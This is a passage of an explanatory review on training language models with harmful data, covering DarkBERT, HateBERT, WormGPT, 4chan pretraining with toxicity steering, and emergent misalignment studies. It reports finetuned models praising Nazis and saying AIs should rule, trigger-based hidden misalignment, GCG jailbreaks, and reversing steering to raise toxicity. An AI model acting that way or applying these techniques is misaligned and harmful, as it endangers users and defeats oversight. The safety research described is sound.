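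The forum test came closest to an analyst's daily work. Two specialists from a threat intelligence company read 1,873 threads from RaidForums, a large hacking forum, and marked 249 as noteworthy, meaning that an analyst should know about them. Examples of noteworthy threads were offers of stolen company data or of serious malware. The specialists agreed fairly well on a shared sample of 150 threads, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), and settled their differences by discussion. DarkBERT's F1 score was nearly double BERT's, but it found only 45% of the noteworthy threads. It could help an analyst decide what to read first, but an analyst who read only the threads it flagged would miss more than half of the noteworthy ones.

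Masking improved leak site detection by about four points, probably because it removed meaningless strings. It made little difference on forum threads, although Jin and colleagues point out that masking a web address can hide that the victim is a large company.

In the last test, the models had to produce words related to a given drug. In one example, the researchers hid the drug's name in the title of an advertisement for Dutch MDMA pills. DarkBERT's suggestions included "pills", "speed" and "oxy". A BERT model finetuned on a Reddit forum about drugs suggested "singer" and "sculptor", apparently because "Dutch" often comes before a profession on the ordinary web.

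The numbers were less one-sided. DarkBERT, further finetuned on drug pages, got 60% of its top 20 suggestions right, compared with 45% for the Reddit model. Among the top 50, DarkBERT got 42% right and the Reddit model 52%. Help Net Security's *DarkBERT could help automate dark web mining for cyber threat intelligence* wrongly reported that DarkBERT had won every test. The researchers partly blame the answer key, which lacked dark web slang such as "Tesla" and "champagne", so some of DarkBERT's correct suggestions counted as errors. This seems fair, but they didn't rescore the test with a better key.

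Dark web text helped most when the task depended on jargon and there were few labelled examples. Both were true of the leak site and forum tests, so the results can't show which mattered more.

### Safeguards and remaining doubts

Jin and colleagues released only the version of DarkBERT trained on masked text, and they did not release the corpus. Researchers must request access to the model through a form. A co-author explained on the paper's Hugging Face page, *DarkBERT* (2023), that the team wanted to limit the model to academic research. According to PromptLayer's *DarkBERT*, applicants need an institutional email address and must explain their research, someone reviews each request by hand, and nobody may share the model. These controls are close to those Oakden-Rayner wanted for GPT-4chan.

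The protection of personal data is less convincing. The list of masked items doesn't include people's names, home addresses or credit card numbers, all of which appear in stolen data. The team says that "extensive testing" with fill-in-the-blank prompts revealed nothing sensitive, but gives no numbers, and accepts that more sophisticated attacks might succeed. The reported batch size and number of steps imply that training went through the corpus dozens of times, which makes the model more likely to memorise its data. Releasing only the masked version and restricting access both reduce the risk, but nobody seems to have measured how much remains.

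Discarding images also doesn't remove all illegal or abusive material. Text can describe the sexual abuse of children, and the researchers mention no filter for such text.

Criminals could use DarkBERT to find stolen data for sale, but this would help them only a little, since they can already read the forums and sellers want to be found. A gang might also use a detector to check whether its own pages would escape notice, which is a better reason to restrict access.

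### HateBERT and the language of banned communities

Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) had already used the same approach on hateful language. In *HateBERT*, they continued BERT's training on about 1.5 million comments from Reddit communities that the site had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. They chose whole communities because searching for swear words would have missed a lot. Only 17% of the messages contained a word that a standard dictionary rates as strongly offensive.

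The training clearly changed how HateBERT completes sentences. When the researchers had both models complete a sentence beginning "Women are", BERT's top suggestions were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were all insults. Such suggestions would be a serious defect in a chatbot, but not in a model used for detection.

The team then finetuned both models to detect abuse in three collections of tweets. They report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for abusive and harmless tweets:

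| Dataset | What it labels | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2019 | Offensive language | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| AbusEval | Insults aimed at a person or group | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| HatEval | Hate speech against migrants and women | 0.480 | 0.516 |

Caselli and colleagues say that HateBERT beat BERT on all three, but the difference on OffensEval is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so only the other two gains are convincing. The best systems in the original OffensEval and HatEval competitions scored higher than HateBERT, by a large margin on HatEval (0.651 to 0.516).

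HateBERT's advantage didn't always carry over to a new dataset. When the team finetuned the models on HatEval and tested them on the other two datasets, HateBERT did about three points worse than BERT. HatEval labels abuse of anyone except migrants and women as harmless, so a model that learns its labels well will miss other abuse, even with special pretraining.

Small differences between such models are also easy to overrate. In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), both BERT and HateBERT scored above 0.91 on one dataset under some settings and only 0.454 under others, which suggests that training sometimes failed outright. RoBERTa's training may have failed in the same way in the DarkBERT tests.

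HateBERT's makers were much more open than DarkBERT's, publishing both the model and the Reddit comments. They removed usernames and community names, and said that they could not realistically ask members of banned communities for consent. They also searched Reddit for a small sample of the messages and found none.

Publishing the model seems harmless enough, for the same reason that DarkBERT is fairly safe. Publishing the comments is riskier, because anyone can use them to train a text generator, as Kilcher did with an archive of /pol/. That archive was already public and far larger, so releasing the comments probably added little danger. Still, DarkBERT's makers were right to treat the corpus as more sensitive than the model.

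### WormGPT and other criminal chatbots

Criminals have also bought chatbots that, unlike DarkBERT, write text. One of them, WormGPT, appeared on Hack Forums in the summer of 2023. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025) attributes it to a Portuguese hacker known as "Last". WormGPT cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, according to Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025), and one of its creators soon shut it down after it attracted publicity.

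The seller reportedly trained WormGPT on data about malware, but he didn't disclose the datasets, so outsiders couldn't check. The product used GPT-J, the same base model as GPT-4chan. GPT-J had not been trained to refuse requests, so it would have written a fraudulent email even without training on malware data. The extra training may have improved the product, or the claim may have been mostly advertising.

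Later products that used the name relied even less on special data. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, examined two versions advertised on BreachForums, another criminal forum. CyberScoop's *Uncensored AI tool traced to Mistral, xAI Grok* reports that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. Rapid7's *AI Goes on Offense* describes them as "wrappers around mainstream models". The sellers had renamed a general model and arranged for it to answer requests that it would normally refuse.

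Two products are a small sample, and other sellers may have done some training themselves. CyberScoop reports that such tools are usually assembled from open-source models and other software, and sellers could finetune those models. But there seems to be no public evidence that a secret collection of malware data made any of these tools unusually capable. If the danger comes mainly from general models, keeping criminal text out of training corpora would do little to stop these products. The companies behind the models would have to detect misuse and close the accounts responsible, which is impossible once someone has downloaded an open-weight model.

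Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* lists "DarkBERT" among the uncensored models that criminals use. The KAIST model can't write phishing emails, so either a seller borrowed its name for another model or the article listed it by mistake.

### Specialised detectors in 2025 and 2026

DarkBERT and HateBERT are old models, but both are still used. S2W said in 2025 that its commercial products used DarkBERT to classify illegal pages and track ransomware gangs. Caselli and colleagues' download page for HateBERT, *hateBERT*, showed 8,140 downloads in a month in mid-2026. That number doesn't measure how many moderation teams rely on the model, since students and researchers use it as a standard point of comparison.

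S2W has also built a newer encoder, CyBERTuned, for security reports and logs. It keeps some of the technical details that DarkBERT's makers masked, such as IP addresses and file hashes, because analysts often need them to identify an attack. The company also uses general technology. In 2024 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on Copilot for Security, according to S2W's *German AI Magazine 'AI MAG' Introduces DarkBERT* (2024). It now sells its own generative AI platform.

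S2W claims that DarkBERT "consistently surpasses" general-purpose models in all these uses, but it gives no figures and has an obvious interest in making the claim. The 2023 tests can't settle whether it's true, because they compared DarkBERT only with BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller than current models. A current general model was trained on far more of the web, probably including a good deal of criminal slang, and a moderator can give it a written policy and ask whether a post breaks it. No independent test of DarkBERT against such a model seems to exist.

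A specialised encoder could be worth using even if it were less accurate than a general model. It is small enough to run cheaply on millions of pages, and a security team can run it on its own computers instead of sending stolen files to an outside company. The team could also use the encoder to pick out suspicious pages, then have a general model or an analyst read those more closely.

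## Adding 4chan to pretraining to make toxicity easier to remove

HateBERT got better at recognising abuse after training on abusive comments. Kenneth Li, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University asked whether a model that writes text could also benefit from such data. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, they pretrained small models on ordinary web pages mixed with posts from the /pol/ archive that Kilcher had used. These models wrote more toxic text than a model trained on web pages alone, but less after the team applied common methods for reducing toxicity.

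Developers usually do the opposite and filter harmful data out of pretraining. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) removed every author whose posts set off a safety classifier more than 12% of the time. It argued that cleaning only the finetuning data was not enough, because the model would still remember offensive language from pretraining. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes automated filters for sexual and other harmful content.

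Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that removing toxic text from training data made a model less likely to write such text but also worse at recognising it. According to *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), the developers of Llama 2 chose not to filter unsafe text thoroughly, partly so that the model would be useful for detecting hate speech. They warned that the model might behave harmfully without careful alignment. Li's team went further and added toxic text on purpose.

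### Concepts as directions

When a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. A list of 1,000 numbers specifies a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. If toxicity is one of those concepts, the activations for an insult lie further along its direction than the activations for a recipe.

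Researchers look for such a direction with a linear probe. They collect activations for texts people have labelled toxic or harmless, then fit a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights give the direction that best separates the two groups. The probe's accuracy on new texts shows how cleanly the activations separate toxic texts from harmless ones.

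A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j other than i

Here v_i is the direction of concept i, scaled to length one, and v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is 0 when a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 when it lies on the same line as another, even if the two point opposite ways.

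Suppose a model has only two dimensions for three concepts: medicine, sport and toxicity. If their directions are at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If medicine is at 0 degrees, sport at 20 and toxicity at 100, the entanglement of toxicity falls to 0.17, while that of medicine and sport rises to 0.94. If an engineer then pushes the activations 10 units away from toxicity, they also move 5 units along the medicine direction in the first arrangement, which could garble a text about medicine, but only 1.7 units in the second.

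Li's team suspected that a concept rare in the training data ends up heavily entangled with others, because the model gains little by separating them. Filtering makes toxicity rare, so it might leave a model whose toxicity is hard to suppress without damaging something else.

### The toy experiment

The team first tested this idea on a tiny transformer (the standard design for language models) with four activations per token. The training data came from three artificial sources, which produced sequences of the same four symbols but each followed a different rule for which symbol came next. This gave the model twelve features to fit into four dimensions. They then reduced the data from one source to various fractions of the amount from the others, and trained ten models at each level.

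With little data, the features of the rare source were more entangled than the other features. As the data increased, their entanglement fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

This supports the hypothesis, but extra data only brought the rare features level with the common ones. The models also packed their features poorly. If twelve directions are spread as evenly as possible in four dimensions, the formula for the minimum gives √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. A real language model has many more dimensions and an unknown number of concepts, so it might not behave the same way.

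### Pretraining on 4chan

The main experiment used OLMo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters. The clean data came from C4, a large collection of web pages that its makers had filtered for quality and toxicity. The researchers trained every model on the same clean text, about 20 billion tokens, and increased the share of added 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture.

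Adding 4chan data had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52% for every mixture. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan data to 32.8% with 20% 4chan data, comparing models trained on the same number of tokens. Random guessing scores 25%, so these small models had little knowledge that the 4chan data could have reduced.

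The team then compared probes on the clean model and the model with 25% 4chan data, using 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. The 4chan model's probes were more accurate by only about one percentage point on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More of its heads had very accurate probes, which matters because the team's main method for reducing toxicity uses only the heads with the most accurate probes.

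They also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about six toxic tokens for the clean model and eleven for the 4chan model, and concluded that the 4chan model had a better understanding of toxicity. But its list includes "stupid" and "worst" as well as "Jew" and "Jews", which aren't toxic words, although /pol/ users often write them in abusive posts. Pushing a model away from this direction might make it less likely to mention Jews at all, a possibility the team didn't test. The clean model's list has a similar problem, since it includes "Gay".

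### Steering the model away from toxicity

The team's main method was inference-time intervention, which changes a model's activations while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. They chose the 30 attention heads with the most accurate probes. Each time the model generated a token, the software shifted the activations of those heads:

a′ = a − k v

Here a is the head's original activation, v is the toxicity direction for that head, and k sets the size of the shift. The researchers tried weak, medium and strong settings.

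They also tried prompting the model to write respectful, unbiased text, supervised finetuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP in the table), a set of unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic continuations. They scored the continuations with Perspective, here on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a correction damages the model's general language ability. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

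| Correction | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
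| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Before correction, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but any of the corrections made it less toxic than the clean model on both tests. Steering worked best when 4chan made up 10% of the pretraining data. With more than that, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. The team advises developers to find the right proportion by experiment and doesn't offer 10% as a general rule.

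The DPO result may be the most useful in practice, because developers already use DPO and it needs no extra software after training. DPO cut the 4chan model's RealToxicityPrompts score to 13.0, less than half the clean model's 29.7, at almost the same loss. Supervised finetuning benefited much less from the 4chan data.

### How strong the evidence is

The table makes steering look better than it is, because the same setting can damage some models more than others. It is fairer to compare models at similar loss. The 4chan model scored 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts with medium steering (loss 2.85), and the clean model scored 13.3 with strong steering (loss 2.88), so the 4chan data brought no real benefit on this test at that level of damage. The 4chan model's advantage on ToxiGen is much larger, but the team also fitted its probes on ToxiGen statements. If the steering directions came from those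 probes, ToxiGen may be an unusually favourable test.

Strong steering also made the 4chan model worse at predicting web text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, nearly doubling its perplexity from about 14 to 25. Garbled text can get a low toxicity score, so some of the drop in measured toxicity may come from worse writing. The benchmark results don't show whether this happened, because they are for models without any correction.

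Evidence for the proposed mechanism is mixed. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, steering should do less harm to the model's other abilities. Weak steering fits this prediction, since it raised the loss by 0.03 in both models but cut the ToxiGen score by 33 points in the 4chan model and by only 5 in the clean one. However, medium and strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss about twice as much as the clean model's, possibly because the same setting produces a larger shift in the 4chan model.

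Another explanation is that the 4chan model learned to tell its two sources apart. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe how a model trained on a mixture of sources implicitly guesses which one it is continuing:

p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

Here f is the source of the text, such as C4 or 4chan. A polite prompt makes 4chan an unlikely source, so the model could switch to writing like an ordinary web page without having a better internal representation of toxicity. Steering could have a similar effect. Switching sources could explain a good part of the drop in toxicity, but not all of it, because a model that merely switched to C4 would be about as toxic as the clean model, and the corrected 4chan model was less toxic than that.

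The team didn't train a model on C4 and a politer forum, which would have helped to separate these explanations. They describe 4chan as almost completely toxic, but Perspective rated only 37% of the archive's posts above 0.5. The mixture with 10% 4chan data may therefore have been only about 4% toxic text, and the other 4chan posts were still a kind of informal conversation that is less common in C4.

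The researchers also tested resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They used GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

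The DPO result avoids most of these problems and is the best reason to take the idea seriously, but it comes from very small models trained on little text. The benefit could shrink with scale for two reasons. A filtered corpus of trillions of tokens probably still contains a lot of toxic language, so a large model may already have seen enough to represent toxicity clearly. Larger models also have more dimensions, which should reduce entanglement.

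The argument also depends on the kind of harm. A model can know what an insult is and never write one, so a clear concept of toxicity does little damage by itself. Knowing how to make a weapon is dangerous in itself, so leaving those instructions out of the training data makes more sense. Training on 4chan could also make a model less truthful. The team didn't measure this, although /pol/ is full of conspiracy theories and Yotsuba's TruthfulQA score fell after finetuning on the same archive.

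### If someone removes the correction

A developer who adopts this method first makes the base model more toxic and then relies on a correction. Releasing the base model would give the public the more toxic version, which scored 8 points higher than the clean model on ToxiGen and 15 points higher on RealToxicityPrompts. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can make sure the correction always runs, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the prompt or the steering software. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* raised the same problem in 2020 about separate safety classifiers, which users of a released model can ignore.

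A user could also reverse the steering to make a model more toxic. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, found a toxicity direction in Pythia-1B, another small open model, and added different multiples of it to the activations. Moving from the most negative multiple to the most positive raised their toxicity measures from 0.47 to 0.69. Li's team tested only steering away from toxicity, but if 4chan data makes the toxicity direction cleaner, it may also make a model easier to steer towards abuse.

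DPO is harder to remove because it changes the parameters, but it seems to leave much of the underlying toxicity in place. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) summarises earlier work by Andrew Lee and colleagues, who found that the components promoting toxic words largely survive DPO, and that many small changes elsewhere in the model route the activations around them. Coalson and colleagues saw something similar when they took prompts to which Pythia-1B tended to respond with a toxic word and tracked that word's probability from layer to layer. The DPO-trained version differed from the original only in the last three layers, and the probability fell only from 0.16 to 0.13.

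Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* that light finetuning undoes such corrections. They tried to restore toxicity by finetuning corrected models on either ten toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones.

Li's team treats this weakness as an argument for its method. If post-training can't remove what a model knows about toxicity, a developer may as well make that knowledge clear enough to control. This is reasonable if the developer keeps control of the model, but for an open-weight release, the same evidence is a reason to put less toxicity into the training data.

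Sepahvand and colleagues try to erase the distinction between toxic and harmless text in a model's activations, which Li's team wants to sharpen. Their method trains a small classifier to predict from the activations whether a token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation, and trains the language model to make those predictions fail. A second loss keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to the original. On GPT-2 Small, average toxicity fell to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO, and the researchers report that their method withstood attempts to restore toxicity better than the alternatives did.

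The two approaches could work together, since a clearer toxicity direction might be easier to erase, but neither team tried this. Erasure is also difficult in larger models. Atil and colleagues fitted probes at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that most pairs of toxicity directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so removing one direction throughout the model would miss much of the toxicity. Inference-time intervention avoids this by using a separate direction for each head. Atil and colleagues' own method changed nine layers and reduced toxicity by only 6% to 24% across four models.

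### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can teach a model about harmful material without showing it the original text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web documents for harm and had a language model rewrite the harmful ones with explanations and context. One page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child what lynching was and why it was wrong.

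They turned the most harmful documents into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, then turned those conversations into short moral lessons. They also marked unsafe passages with a special tag. As the model wrote, a search procedure compared several continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the tag.

The team pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them ordinary safety training and then finetuned them on mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

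| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Tags and the search procedure added | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. That fits Li's argument, but the strictest filter also removed a lot of text that was only slightly sensitive, and losing that variety may also have made the model less safe.

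Unlike adding raw 4chan posts, rewriting makes the base model safer from the start. Even without the search procedure, it completed harmful prompts much less often than a base model trained on ordinary web text. But rewriting takes a lot of computation. The team generated about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, and needed a language model that could already interpret the harmful originals.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests part of Li's claim at a larger scale. The team, which overlaps with Maini's, trained models of the same size as Maini's on 600 billion tokens, roughly 30 times as much text as Li used. They introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags at the start of training, after 20%, after 60% or never. With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four.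 The safest were the two that started with only safe text and had the other material added after 20% or 60% of training.

Sam and colleagues say this complements Li's findings, but it is not a replication. The model trained only on safe text also missed the refusals and moral lessons, which could explain its poor result even if seeing abuse has no benefit. Their probe results are closer to Li's, since models that saw tagged material from the beginning separated safe and harmful text most clearly in their activations. This suggests that developers can also get the clear representation Li's team wanted by labeling data, without adding more toxic text.

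### Labelling and penalising toxic text

Li's team compared its method with two simpler labeling methods from earlier work by Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues. One added a numerical toxicity score to each training text, and the other added a sentence labeling the text as toxic or not. At test time, the researchers prompted the model with the label for harmless text. The sentence labels lowered the ToxiGen score to 19.0, but the RealToxicityPrompts score was still 30.1, hardly better than the uncorrected clean model's. Weakly steering the 4chan model produced lower toxicity scores on both tests than either labeling method, as well as a lower loss.

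A few abusive sentences in a prompt may also outweigh a label for polite text. Castillo and colleagues try to prevent this by putting the labels in a separate channel. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, receives a list of features that the next passage should or shouldn't have, drawn from a vocabulary of 844. The part of the model that writes can read this channel but can't change it. In their tests, the model resisted hostile prompts much better than comparable models that relied on prompting or steering. This protects an operator from users who control only the prompt, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can set the channel however they like.

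*IF-GUIDE* uses toxic text as an example of what not to write. The researchers estimate how much each token in the training data contributes to toxic output and select up to 2% of the tokens. During training, they reverse the usual objective for those tokens:

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p(toxic tokens)

The first part rewards the model for predicting ordinary tokens, and the second penalises it for giving toxic tokens a high probability. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

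They tested this by having Pythia-1B write 25 continuations for each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts. With normal training, at least one continuation was toxic for 59% of the prompts. Filtering toxic documents out of the training data reduced this to 36%, DPO to 43% and the new method to 6.5%. Filtering did not worsen perplexity, while the new method raised it from 18.7 to 22.2.

Coalson and colleagues say that models trained this way do not encode toxic representations, but their own steering test casts doubt on this. When they pushed the penalised model's activations backwards along its toxicity direction, both toxicity measures rose to 1.0, the maximum. The model had apparently learned what to avoid in a way that someone with access to its activations could reverse.

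Filtering doesn't reliably prevent a model from producing harmful material either. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on datasets after an automatic filter had removed every image it flagged as unsafe. All the models still produced unsafe images, and the rate reached 23.1% when the training images came from the real web. Finetuning on only safe images then increased the rate for every model tested.

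## Finetuning on insecure code and bad advice

Models trained on 4chan posts wrote like 4chan users, as expected. Emergent misalignment, which researchers first described in February 2025, is more surprising because the harmful behaviour spreads well beyond the subject of the training data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

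### The insecure code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature. They finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asks for help with a program, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw but doesn't mention the flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code also lets everyone with access to the computer read, change and run the copy.

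After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o rated each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. By this measure, 20% of the finetuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. In some answers, the finetuned model praised Nazi ideology or recommended crimes, and in one it wrote that AIs are superior to humans and should rule the world.

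Betley and colleagues chose questions likely to reveal such behaviour, so the 20% doesn't mean that one in five ordinary conversations would show it. They say their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, and much lower for the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, stayed below 10%. But when the researchers asked for answers as Python code, the rate rose in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. The closer a question's format was to the training data, the more misaligned the answers were. A developer who finetunes a model on code and then tests it only in ordinary chat could miss the problem.

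### What the control models rule out

Finetuning can change a model's behaviour in many ways, so the team trained several other models for comparison. They finetuned one on the same 6,000 requests, but with secure code as the answers. It did not become misaligned, which rules out both finetuning in general and finetuning on code as the cause.

Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its training examples the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned either, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on the intent implied by the assistant's reply. An assistant that gives an unsuspecting user a flawed program is doing harm, even though the same program would help a teacher who asked for it.

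The researchers also tested models finetuned to comply with harmful requests. These models did what users asked but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave harmful answers to innocent questions. This difference suggests that finetuning on insecure code does more than remove a model's safety training.

The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has no safety training to lose, also gave misaligned answers after the team finetuned it on insecure code, and at a higher rate than the post-trained version. This is further evidence against this suspicion, but it is weaker than it looks. The base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a web application. Some of its answers, such as a script that displays "join my cult", count equally well as insecure code and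 as misalignment.

In another version, the model became misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. Ordinary tests without the trigger would not reveal the problem. This resembles the backdoors used in data poisoning, except that the hidden behaviour is much broader than anything in the training examples.

The team also checked whether stopping training early would help. In Qwen, misalignment began to rise after about 40 training steps. By then the model had started to learn the coding task but was still improving, so stopping there would lose part of what the finetuning was meant to teach.

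### Bad advice has the same effect

Many datasets besides insecure code have this effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. The questions for each subject came with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Finetuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong sets made it broadly misaligned, while finetuning it on the correct sets did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

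The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to catch. Someone reviewing training data will notice advice never to see a doctor but may well overlook a plausible error in a technical explanation.

Wang and colleagues then replaced example answers with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training favours those that score well. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so they concluded that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

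Turner and colleagues built smaller datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. Finetuning on them caused misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters. One model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, the highest rate reported, while remaining coherent 99% of the time. These datasets and Betley's insecure code are public, so other researchers can easily repeat the experiments, but people who want a misaligned model can also use them to train one.

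Researchers still dispute how broad this misalignment is. In the online discussion of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a commenter argued that a model that moves from bad medical advice to bad financial advice has changed topic but is still giving advice, so the experiments show that misalignment does not cross domains easily. The reply was that the dispute is mostly about the definition of "broad". The commenter has a point about the advice datasets and the weak results in Qwen, but it is hard to call the misalignment narrow when a model trained on code with insecure file permissions goes on to praise Nazis.

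### A bad character learned in pretraining

The leading explanation is that finetuning strengthens a bad character the model learned in pretraining. The pretraining corpus contains text by and about all kinds of people, including villains and swindlers, and a model must learn to imitate them to predict that text. In a simplified picture, the model gives each character a weight, and characters with more weight have more influence on its answers. Training on flawed code can then lower the loss by teaching every character to write such code, or by giving more weight to characters who would write it anyway.

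Suppose a model's behavior is a mix of two characters. A careful assistant has a weight of 99% and writes flawed code 5% of the time, while a malicious one has a weight of 1% and writes it 90% of the time. If the weights follow Bayes' rule, one flawed answer raises the malicious character's weight to 15%, and a second raises it to 77%. The malicious character's other habits also become more common. If a teacher asks for flawed code for a security class, the careful assistant supplies it as readily as the malicious one, so the weights stay the same. The numbers are invented and real finetuning doesn't apply Bayes' rule, but the example shows how training on a narrow task could have a broad effect and why the security class request would prevent it.

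Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a small number of active features, chosen from a very large set. Each feature has a direction in the model's activations, much as toxicity did in the 4chan experiment, but researchers don't have to decide beforehand which concepts to look for. For each feature they calculated

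Δ = average activation after finetuning − average activation before

on 44 test questions. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 that increased most. They then steered GPT-4o along each of these directions and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

The strongest feature, named the "toxic persona", was most active in web text on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also activated on role-play jailbreak prompts. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering the finetuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Its activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Several of the other features represented sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

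Consistent with this, the written reasoning of the o3-mini models trained on wrong answers sometimes referred to taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

The damage was also easy to reverse, though not completely. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and finetuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. So few examples could plausibly do this if the insecure-code training had mainly promoted one existing character over another. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

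### What the persona features leave unexplained

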